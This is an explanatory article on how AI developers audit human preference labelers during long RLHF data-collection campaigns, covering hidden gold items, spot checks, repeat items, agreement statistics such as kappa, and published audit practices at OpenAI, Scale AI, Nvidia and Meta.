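# Auditing preference labelers during long data-collection campaigns: hidden gold items, spot checks and drift detection

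## Why keep checking labelers after they have been trained?

Preference labelers are people whom AI developers pay to say which of two or more model responses is better. A comparison is a prompt with its candidate responses. Developers use many thousands of labeled comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the response people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers learn the goal from people instead of writing it as a formula because success is hard to define and measure in many tasks.

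Labelers often pass a test and some training before they start. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used a screening test to help choose about 40 contractors, trained them for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room. But a campaign can keep collecting comparisons from the same pool of labelers for weeks or months after that. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers a batch every week for six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and developers expect to discard more of the data from them. They hope for the largest gains from the later batches, so a labeler who does well in week one but gets careless in week five damages the more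 valuable data.

### From one choice to the chatbot

MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response works through numbered factors in 356 words, while the second uses 53 words and leaves the choice to personal taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreements between labelers in this dataset. Suppose a labeler picks the shorter response.

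The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This is a logistic function of only the difference in reward. If the short response has a reward of 1.5 and the long one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeler picks the short one is 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

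Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices more probable, and the adjustment is larger the further a choice departs from the model's prediction. In the example, a click on the short response widens the reward gap by an amount proportional to 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a click on the long response narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73, almost three times as much. Careless clicks therefore do harm, but how much depends on whether the errors are random or favor one side. If a labeler judges four comparisons in five with care and flips a coin on the rest (an attentiveness rate, η, of 0.8), the share of choices for the short response falls from 73% to 68%, and the reward gap that fits the data shrinks from 1 to about 0.78. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly. A labeler who always picks the longer response does more damage, because all the errors favor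 long responses.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They also asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, so one lapse of attention could introduce many errors into the training data.

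AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, but Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Why one disagreement proves little

In most comparisons, neither choice is wrong, so a developer can't tell whether a labeler is careful by looking for wrong answers. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be correct or both wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that traditional quality-control methods fail on preference data because no true label exists for each item.

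Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as split when labelers preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Labelers split on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a second dataset with three to five labelers per pair. The researchers then read samples of the split cases and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per case. Differences over length were a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. The necklace prompt is one of the length cases. Standard reward models trained on these data scored the two responses about as far apart when labelers had split as when they had agreed.

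A single disagreement is weak evidence that a labeler is guessing. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a typical labeler disagreed with a colleague on about 27 comparisons in 100, while someone flipping a coin would disagree on about 50. If one labeler in twenty flips coins, a single disagreement raises the probability that a given labeler is one of them from 5% to about 9%. Passing a screening test does not establish that a labeler is reliable either: a second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without the test, agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time.

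Disagreement between labelers is not always a fault. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's own beliefs and experience. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, ties the question to the labeler's role. Some labelers extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Others supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Still others represent a population and have some authority of their own over how the system behaves. Low agreement is a warning sign if the labelers stand in for the designers or report on a fact, but if they represent a population, it may reflect real differences among its members.

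### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate: the share of items on which a labeler's choice matches another labeler's choice, or matches a reference label (the answer against which a developer scores the labeler). Its weakness is that people who never read a word still agree some of the time. Chance-corrected measures, most of them called kappa (κ), allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

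A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's κ calculates chance agreement from how often each labeler gives each answer. In the invented examples below, two pairs of labelers each judged 100 comparisons between a longer and a shorter response. Each labeler in the first pair chose the longer response 80 times, and each labeler in the second pair chose it 50 times.

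| Pair | Both chose longer | Both chose shorter | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 | 7 | 26 | 74% | 68% | 0.19 |
| Second | 37 | 37 | 26 | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |

Both pairs have the same raw agreement, but most of the first pair's agreement could come from a shared preference for longer responses. κ also depends on the formula used. Randolph's version sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers, regardless of how often labelers choose each one, and would give both pairs 0.48. A κ value is therefore hard to interpret unless the variant is named.

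By a common convention for Randolph's κ, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent. Preference data score poorly by such standards. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a weighted Cohen's κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Many of the disagreements come from differences in taste, so a low κ is weak evidence that the labelers were careless. A labeler's κ is more useful when compared with the same labeler's earlier κ on similar material.

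### What can go wrong after a good start

Four different problems can lower the quality of a labeler's work during a campaign, and they call for different responses.

Fatigue is the most familiar reason labelers get worse after training. A tired labeler still tries but draws distinctions less finely, so agreement falls and the same answer tends to come several times in a row. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, saw both signs when three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Randolph's κ, a measure of agreement, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. The students sped up most early on, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most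 sharply after their pace had levelled off, so speed was a poor guide to agreement. Fatigue is only one possible explanation, since the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines.

A labeler who takes shortcuts stops weighing the responses and follows a quicker rule, such as always choosing the left one or the longer one. Position or length then predicts their choices too well, and they often fail attention checks, which are items so easy that any labeler who reads them answers correctly. Labelers who sincerely prefer detail also tend to choose longer responses, so that tendency alone doesn't prove they are taking shortcuts. The change can be abrupt. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labeled 200 images with ten attention checks mixed in. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply, and passed six checks. Another passed eight,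 although their accuracy fell in the second half of the session before partly recovering. The researchers picked these cases for their distinct curves, so they show forms that decline can take but not how common it is. In a more blatant case, Futurism relays an account of internal documents from the labeling company Scale AI, in which contractors on a project for Google submitted gibberish and many still got paid.

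A labeler whose standard has changed is as careful as before but means something different by "better". After hundreds of padded answers, for instance, someone may start to mark answers down for length that seemed fine in the first week. The labeler then gives a certain kind of answer more or less often than before, but stays consistent within each period. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, reports a possible case. One of its two labelers marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, done on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. Hidden repeats could not confirm a change, because only two of the 80 repeated items moved into the "annoying" category and none moved out, which is too few to rule out chance.

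The fourth problem is that someone else may be using the labeler's account, or a chatbot may be making the choices. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in this way. Detectors of machine-written text are of little use when labelers only pick A or B. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead examine how workers' answers correlate with one another after accounting for a language model's answers. Labelers who rely on a model can be expected to drift towards its pattern of choices. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found such a shift when labelers merely saw a model's suggestions. They did not work any faster, so timing may not reveal that a model was involved.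 Agreement between labelers may even rise, because people who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same choices.

Drift, a lasting change in how a labeler judges comparable items, can come from any of the four causes, and a falling agreement rate does not show which one is responsible.

### The audit tools

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against labels that change over time. Developers have four main tools for doing this. A hypothetical labeler, Ines, judges 400 comparisons a week and is in the fifth week of a campaign.

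A gold item is a comparison with an answer fixed in advance, which the developer mixes into normal work without marking it. For example, Ines, a labeler, sees a prompt asking how many days separate 3 March and 17 March. One response gives 14 in a single line, and the other, which is warmer and longer, gives 12. The instructions put correctness above tone, so the fixed answer is the first response, but Ines chooses the second. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) treats a labeler who gets 80% of such items right as 80% accurate. What that accuracy means depends on who fixed the answers, and Coyne argues that gold labels from the designers test whether labelers conform to the designers' views.

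In a spot check, a researcher or reviewer re-judges a sample of finished work. For example, a reviewer takes 20 of the 400 comparisons Ines labeled, judges them without seeing her choices, and disagrees with her on six. On rereading those six, the reviewer finds her choice defensible in four and hasty in two. Spot checks take skilled people's time, but they let a reviewer distinguish defensible disagreements from blunders, a difference that a score doesn't show.

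A repeat item is a comparison that the same labeler sees twice. Suppose Ines prefers the formal of two apology emails in week one and the casual one in week five. Her reversal is informative even if nobody has decided which email is better, though it is less clear what it reveals. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a person who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They interpret this as the lack of any real preference about a routine greeting, and they report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Repeats also can't detect a labeler who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" throughout the campaign when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", because that labeler's answers are consistent.

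Agreement tracking follows a labeler's agreement rate, or κ, over time. Suppose one comparison in ten goes to three people. Ines matched the other two 74% of the time in weeks one to three and 61% in week five, while their agreement with each other held steady. That drop is a reason to look at her recent work, and it may become a flag, an audit result that triggers review, retraining or removal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes the Community Alignment preference dataset, reports that more than 350 people were removed after failing multiple checks. Agreement has to be measured separately for each period, because a running total hides late decline. In the Setswana project, κ over all the batches together ended at 0.76, which counts as excellent, and anyone who watched only that figure would have missed the fall to 0.60.

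## How have AI developers audited labelers in practice?

Companies keep most of their audits of labelers private, but a few research teams have described theirs in some detail. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early account from OpenAI. The team trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Scale AI supplied the labelers, who saw four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for each style task, while the summarization tasks used up to 60,000.

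### Gold items at Scale AI

The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, who then labeled a large set of comparisons. When several of them agreed on an answer, the comparison became a gold item. Scale mixed these items into the work of its freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly.

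Scale varied the share of gold items according to its confidence in each freelancer on each kind of comparison, so a freelancer with a doubtful record presumably saw more of them. This puts the checks where they are most likely to find problems, but a freelancer who gets careless after earning trust may be seeing few gold items by then.

The gold items also became easier to spot as training went on. They all came from the original model, so at first they looked just like the regular items. Training then changed the model's writing, and a freelancer who noticed the difference could have worked carefully only on texts in the older style.

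As a separate check, five different labelers answered 5% of the comparisons. After the data collection, the researchers sampled 100 of these, and two of them labeled each one. They did this for two tasks, and measured how often two people picked the same text out of four:

| Who is compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% (±2) | 46% (±2) |
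| A researcher and a labeler | 44% (±5) | 38% (±5) |
| Two researchers | 62% (±5) | 61% (±5) |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers. The appendix, which these figures follow, assigns them to pairs of labelers.)

The researchers agreed with each other only about six times in ten, so the tasks were hard even for people who knew exactly what they wanted. But they agreed with the labelers far less often, so the freelancers who passed Scale's checks still didn't share the researchers' standard. One likely reason is that the gold answers came mostly from Scale's trusted labelers, and a freelancer could pass by matching those labelers without understanding what the researchers wanted. Scale only sometimes checked quality against a small number of the researchers' own answers.

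On the Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The labelers may have shared a standard that the researchers didn't, but the margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could also be chance. The labelers did favor summaries that copied whole sentences, a shortcut that the checks missed.

### Why the problems came to light late

Ziegler's team collected much of its summarization data online, meaning labelers judged texts from the latest version of the model during training. The system kept at least 1,000 requests in the labelers' queue and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. A careless labeler's choices could therefore be used to train the reward model before that labeler had answered enough gold items for Scale to notice the carelessness.

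Ziegler and colleagues found it difficult to keep label quality high over a long period, and they often discovered a decline only after a training run had finished, sometimes long after. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have been used in training. Deleting them would have helped the next reward model, because each retraining started from scratch on all the labels collected so far, but it would not have undone what the language model had already learned from the old reward model's scores.

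The checks also cost money, since the developer pays for answers to gold items and for work it later throws away. In a short training run, this expense could easily exceed the cost of the labels the researchers used. In their longer runs it was modest, so a serious audit is easier to afford in a long campaign.

Labelers had no quick way to raise an alarm. One night a programming error reversed the reward. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later suggested letting any labeler stop a training run.

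### Batches and closer contact

The same group at OpenAI changed its methods the following year. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent comparisons to labelers in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time to check the labels before using them. They also hired their own labelers, through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, and built a website for the work.

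New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, three kinds of checking continued:

- Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement between labelers. They called these figures "crude measures of quality" and also showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed.
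- The researchers occasionally judged the same comparisons themselves, to measure each labeler's agreement with them.
- Most batches included some comparisons between a summary from a standard model and one written by a person. The researchers tracked how often labelers preferred the model's summary, because a change could mean that the labelers' criteria had drifted.

They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the weakest. They also held office hours, ran a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler by video call.

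The researchers in this project used their own judgments as the reference labels. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired labelers because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. In Coyne's terms, these labelers extended the designers' judgment, so it made sense to treat disagreement with the researchers as an error.

Agreement with the researchers improved a great deal. The raw rates from 2019 and 2020 are not comparable, because the earlier labelers chose among four texts and the later ones between two. Randolph's κ corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 25% and 50%:

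| Reddit summaries | Researcher and labeler | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, four options | 38% (κ = 0.17) | 61% (κ = 0.48) |
| 2020, two options | 77% (κ = 0.54) | 73% (κ = 0.46) |

Researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, and labelers now agreed with researchers at least as often. The 77% agreement between labelers and researchers covers only pairs of summaries from one particular model, where the researchers had labeled most of their own comparisons. For the whole training set they estimate 73%, which is still as high as their agreement with each other. It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from auditing, since the hiring, the training, the contact with labelers and the models all changed at once. Discussion may have mattered a lot, since researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed comparisons with each other.

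The rates also depended heavily on the material, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. A labeler who gets a hard batch can therefore look worse than an equally careful colleague.

The evidence that removing labelers improved the data is weaker. Stiennon and colleagues left out labels from people with poor agreement rates when they trained the reward model, but this did not help, possibly because they had already fired the worst performers.

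Their drift check found that the labelers' preference between the model's summaries and the human ones stayed roughly constant, within noise. This suggests that the group as a whole did not drift, but two labelers drifting in opposite directions would cancel out in such a figure. The figure is also comparable between batches only while the model stays the same, and the project went through four generations of standard models.

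### InstructGPT's entry test

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes how labelers were chosen in more detail than how they were audited afterward. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on each of the first two tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but treated these as soft cutoffs.

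All of this happened before the real work began. Afterwards the researchers gave feedback and refined the instructions. The published account describes no gold items, no shared pool for scoring individual labelers and no rule for removing them. The team may have used such checks without reporting them.

The 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers doesn't show whether agreement changed over time, because it is a single figure with no breakdown by period. A breakdown would also have been hard to interpret, because even a labeler who followed the instructions perfectly would have changed their answers. The instructions changed during the project, and labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

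### Filtering answers instead of people

Some developers collect several judgments of each item and discard those that disagree with the rest. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, up to five people rated each response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. Their vendor also audited the labelers. At least two reviewers looked at every rating, and the vendor removed the work of labelers whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.

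Nvidia used a similar filter on a much larger workforce for the successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 labelers. Scale AI and a second company, Translated, recruited and managed them. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Nvidia kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart.

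Suppose five labelers answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The filter discards the two negative answers, which favored the first response, and the dataset records that the second response is better.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.89 for their finished dataset, which is high compared with the figures for other preference data. They calculated it after discarding the answers that disagreed, so it doesn't show how reliable the average labeler was. They credit the high figure partly to strict recruitment and to removing underperforming labelers, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the pass mark or the number removed.

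The researchers seem to have known little about how the vendors managed their labelers. Labelers from Scale tended to give strong preferences, while those from Translated more often gave slight ones. Wang's team suggests that Scale may have trained its labelers, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, Translated's labelers may have had easier prompts, on which the responses differed less. A developer who can't distinguish between these explanations would also struggle to recognize drift if the vendor changed its training halfway through a campaign.

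*Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students as labelers and filtered only items, not labelers. It removed 15% of its samples because the students could not reach a consensus. This kind of filter can keep a careless choice out of the data, but the labeler who made it will continue as before unless someone also counts how often each labeler's answers are discarded.

### Attention checks and written reasons at Meta

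The instructions for Meta's Community Alignment dataset told labelers to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might want, so Meta couldn't fairly score their choices against its own answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes checks on whether labelers were paying attention and could explain their choices.

Every labeler first completed ten training tasks, each a conversation with several choices. Attention checks made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. In one check, the prompt asks for an essay for a high-school science project, and only one of the four responses is an essay. The others are a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who failed two checks had to leave.

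That rule was weaker than it sounds, because most labelers could not have failed twice, however carelessly they worked. Attention checks made up 9.4% of the ten tasks, so labelers saw slightly less than one each on average, and fewer than half can have seen two or more.

Meta also tested labelers in groups, called queues, of 500 people who shared a country and language. A queue could start the real work only after passing at least 85% of its attention checks. Auditors from Meta and the vendor then read labelers' written reasons for their choices in a random sample of over 1,000 conversations, and at least 85% of the reasons had to be of medium or high quality. A group average like this can hide a few very poor labelers.

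The only check the paper mentions during the main collection is a review of labelers' written explanations. Labelers had to explain 28% of their choices, so the typical labeler, who made 67 comparisons, wrote about 19 explanations. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in the same text or seemed to be using AI to write. The explanations had to be in English so that the vendor could audit them, which limited who could take part.

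Written reasons are useful because an auditor can judge them without deciding which response is better. But they are an indirect check, since a labeler can click at random and then think of a sensible reason for the click. Meta removed more than 350 people in all, roughly one in ten of the 3,603 who contributed to the project.

### Contractors who review contractors

By 2026 some OpenAI projects had more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Other contractors review their work, and one of the reviewers' main jobs is to catch people who use AI. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or any AI tool of their own. They have to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue".

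The clues contractors described to Cox include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. Only speed applies when a labeler just chooses between A and B.

The reviewers are also told not to tell a labeler why they are suspicious, because people could then hide the signs. Stiennon's team, by contrast, showed labelers where they had gone wrong. Secrecy makes sense when a labeler is trying to cheat, but it is unfair to an honest labeler who has misunderstood the task, and a reviewer may not know which kind of labeler they are dealing with. Mercor, a company that employs some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes people once it has confirmed that they used AI, but did not explain how it confirms this.

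### How much goes unreported

The published accounts leave out many of the figures that another developer would need to copy an audit or judge how well it worked:

| Project | Share of work checked | What led to removal | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | A varying share of gold items; 5% judged by five people | Poor results on gold items | Share of gold items, pass mark, number removed |
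| Stiennon and colleagues | 10–20% from a shared pool; some re-judged by researchers | Being among the weakest performers | Pass mark, number fired |
| InstructGPT | None stated after the entry test | None stated | Any continuing check on individuals |
| Community Alignment | 9.4% of training tasks; reasons required for 28% of later choices | Two failed attention checks, or repeated poor reasons | Share of later reasons audited, removals by cause |
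| OpenAI contractors, 2026 | Unknown | Confirmed use of AI, among other causes | Share reviewed, how often reviewers are wrong |

These projects are probably more open than most. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which involved people in labeling or checking. Among the papers with human labeling, only 9% reported using questions with known answers, 13% reported removing labelers and 8% reported giving them feedback. About half measured agreement between labelers, and 34% reported no estimate of quality.

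Klie's team could count only the audits mentioned in the papers, so some may have gone unreported. But the papers came from leading conferences, where the team expected better practice than elsewhere. The collection ends in November 2022 and covers all kinds of text labeling, so it is only a rough guide to preference data today.

Developers publish little about their audits partly because vendors handle some of the quality control. Ziegler's team notes that Scale's customers don't normally see how it selects and filters its labelers. A developer who receives only the finished labels may have no failure rate on gold items to publish.

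Even when papers report agreement, the figure can be hard to use. Klie and colleagues found that many papers base it on too few items or never interpret it. The usual thresholds for interpreting agreement are also arbitrary. *Omni-Reward* calls its agreement substantial at 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, but Krippendorff recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

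The standard advice to inspect a smaller share of the work once a project has settled down is risky in a long campaign. Klie's team suggests doing this, and recommends checking each batch before starting the next. Inspecting less saves money if the early problems were unclear instructions and inexperienced labelers. But the team's paper also lists tiredness and carelessness among the causes of drift, and a developer who cuts back on checks after a good start will have fewer chances to notice either.

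## Which comparisons can serve as hidden gold items?

A careful labeler must almost always get a gold item right, and nobody should be able to tell that it is a test. Many comparisons fail the first condition. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a few unsuitable examples, including two answers to the prompt "What is the history of the bed?" Both trace beds from simple platforms through canopy beds to adjustable ones. A labeler could defend either choice, so a developer who marked one answer as correct in advance would learn nothing when a labeler chose the other.

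### A near-certain answer in an ordinary format

Liu's team derives the two conditions from a model of how labelers behave. In one version, a labeler judges a share η of comparisons with care and flips a coin on the rest. If careful people choose the fixed answer with probability p, this labeler chooses it with probability

ηp + (1 − η) / 2.

The table shows how often three labelers would miss a gold item, depending on how strongly careful people agree about it.

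| Careful people who choose the fixed answer | Always careful (η = 1) | Careful four times in five (η = 0.8) | Always guessing (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 46% | 50% |
| 73% | 27% | 32% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 11% | 50% |

The first two labelers are almost impossible to tell apart on the 55% item, but on the 99% item the one with lapses is wrong about eleven times as often as the other.

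The model also assumes that a labeler takes the same care over gold items as over normal work. This assumption fails if gold items look different, because a labeler can then read only those items carefully.

### Selecting items with a reward model

Liu and colleagues propose a way to find suitable items in the comparisons that are waiting for labels:

1. A trained reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two rewards into a predicted probability that people prefer the first.
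2. The distance of this probability from one half is the comparison's certainty score.
3. The developer keeps the comparisons with the highest scores, from a few tens up to a hundred.
4. Human experts go through these candidates and remove the bad ones.

A pair with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 has a predicted probability of 0.73 and a certainty score of 0.23. If the rewards differ by 3, the score is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Ranking pairs by this score is sensible because, if the reward model's probability is right, the score equals the difference between how often a careful labeler and a coin-flipper would give the fixed answer.

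The candidates come from normal work, so they have the same format, but they are not typical of it. In the team's experiment, the gold pairs had predicted probabilities above 0.9999, which means a reward gap of more than 9. A labeler who has been judging close calls may well notice when one response is plainly terrible. The need for a clear answer therefore conflicts with the need to look like normal work, and the experiment didn't test whether people could pick out the gold items.

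To check the method, the team compared the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B with the recorded preferences in six datasets, which cover summaries, general helpfulness, safety, reasoning and votes from the public website Chatbot Arena. On most datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the recorded preferences among the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Two smaller reward models showed a similar pattern.

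Some of this agreement was easy to reach. The paper describes all six as human preference datasets, but GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so the agreement there is between two models. The team also excluded ties from the Chatbot Arena data, and pairs from a safety dataset when both responses were safe or both unsafe.

Even 90% is too low for an answer key, because if one gold answer in ten is wrong, a flawless labeler will be marked wrong on one gold item in ten. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes in the recorded preferences, and the top hundred pairs in a large dataset will be clearer than the top tenth. Still, the experts' check in step 4 looks necessary, although Liu and colleagues present it as optional.

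### The experiment with 90 labelers

The team then recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and asked them to choose the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine pairs, including the two Skywork was most certain about. Half the participants saw these two pairs unchanged, as real gold items. The other half saw them with a sentence added to the prompt that identified it as an attention check and told them which response to select. The team promised everyone £1, plus £0.50 for passing the check.

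The researchers then looked at the other seven pairs and measured how often people's choices matched the preference recorded in the dataset:

| Type of check | People who got both gold items right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Passing the real gold items seems to predict better work on the other pairs, but the evidence that it predicts this better than passing instructed checks is weak. The 4-point difference between the gaps is about 0.3 of a mistake per person over seven pairs. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 5 points, even if equal numbers had passed and failed.

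The instructed checks were also flawed because the researchers assigned the required answers at random, and some contradicted the task. One prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad, and in the published version the added sentence tells people to select the response that explains how. Someone who missed that sentence but compared the responses carefully and chose the safer one, as the task required, would have failed the check.

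The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that gold items can sort labelers, at least on clear cases. The seven other pairs were clear too, because the team chose pairs for which another reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. Liu and colleagues also suggest that real gold items "exert a stronger influence on annotator behavior", but their comparison can't show this, because careful people would pass more often and do better on the other pairs even if the checks changed nobody's behavior. To test whether gold items make people work harder, the team would have needed to compare a whole group that had checks with a whole group that had none.

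### Easy items and close calls

Many comparisons in a real campaign are much less clear, and a labeler who does well on the easy ones may do badly on the rest. In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) analyzed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on an internal Microsoft platform that supplied data for the company's search engine, among other uses. They grouped workers and questions by error rate and found that the best workers did much better than the worst on hard questions, but that workers differed very little on easy ones.

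The researchers assumed that each of these multiple-choice questions had one correct answer, which most preference comparisons don't have. They counted the majority's answer as correct, so some "errors" on hard questions may have been reasonable minority views. But the finding suggests that easy gold items will catch labelers who don't read the material and miss those who read all of it but judge it poorly. A labeler who can't spot a bad argument in a legal answer could still get every easy item right.

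Harder gold items would test judgment, but they also penalize labelers for having different tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements they studied. Suppose Ines gets 20 gold items a week, and careful labelers choose the fixed answer 73% of the time. She would miss five or six a week on average even if she were never careless.

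A developer can make gold items harder without making them a matter of taste by hiding an error in an otherwise better response. In the comparison about the number of days between 3 March and 17 March, for example, the wrong figure could appear in the third paragraph. Finding it takes work, but labelers who find it should agree on the choice. Such items suit labelers who apply the developer's instructions. They are less useful when labelers represent a population and the developer wants their own opinions, so the gold items would then be mainly attention checks.

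*DARC* (2026), a study of how to choose responses when people disagree, used attention checks to see whether people were reading and gold items to see whether they followed the scoring guidelines. Its grounds for exclusion included failing more than two attention checks and answering outside the allowed range on more than 20% of gold items. The example settings in *Quality Control Features*, the documentation for the labeling program Potato, set the pass mark on gold items at 70%. A mark that low allows for honest disagreement but also lets more careless work through.

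### When the reward model sets the test

Liu's method uses a reward model to choose the items for checking the next reward model's training data, so an error in the first model can spread to the second.

Suppose a reward model has learned from earlier labels that longer responses are better. In many of the pairs it is most certain about, a long response will beat a short one. If these pairs are used as gold items, labelers who like long responses will pass, while a labeler who rightly marks down padding will fail and may have to leave. The next set of labels will then favor length even more, and the next reward model will be even more certain that longer responses are better.

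Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that a reward model's confidence is a poor guide to human agreement when they tested the same Skywork model on MultiPref. The model gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where no labeler had rejected the majority's choice. On pairs that most labelers had called a tie, the average was still 0.76, although it should be near 0.5. These are averages, and the model may be more reliable at the extremes, as the 90% figure suggests. But a test that leaves out ties, as Liu's did for Chatbot Arena, can't show how often the model is very confident about pairs that people consider equal.

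Experts can catch many of these errors, especially if they judge the candidates without seeing the model's answer, but they only see the pairs that the model selects. If a reward model can't detect a wrong date in the third paragraph, it may score the two responses about equally or score the one with the error much higher. In the first case the pair never reaches the experts. In the second they may discard it, even though it would make an excellent gold item with the answer reversed.

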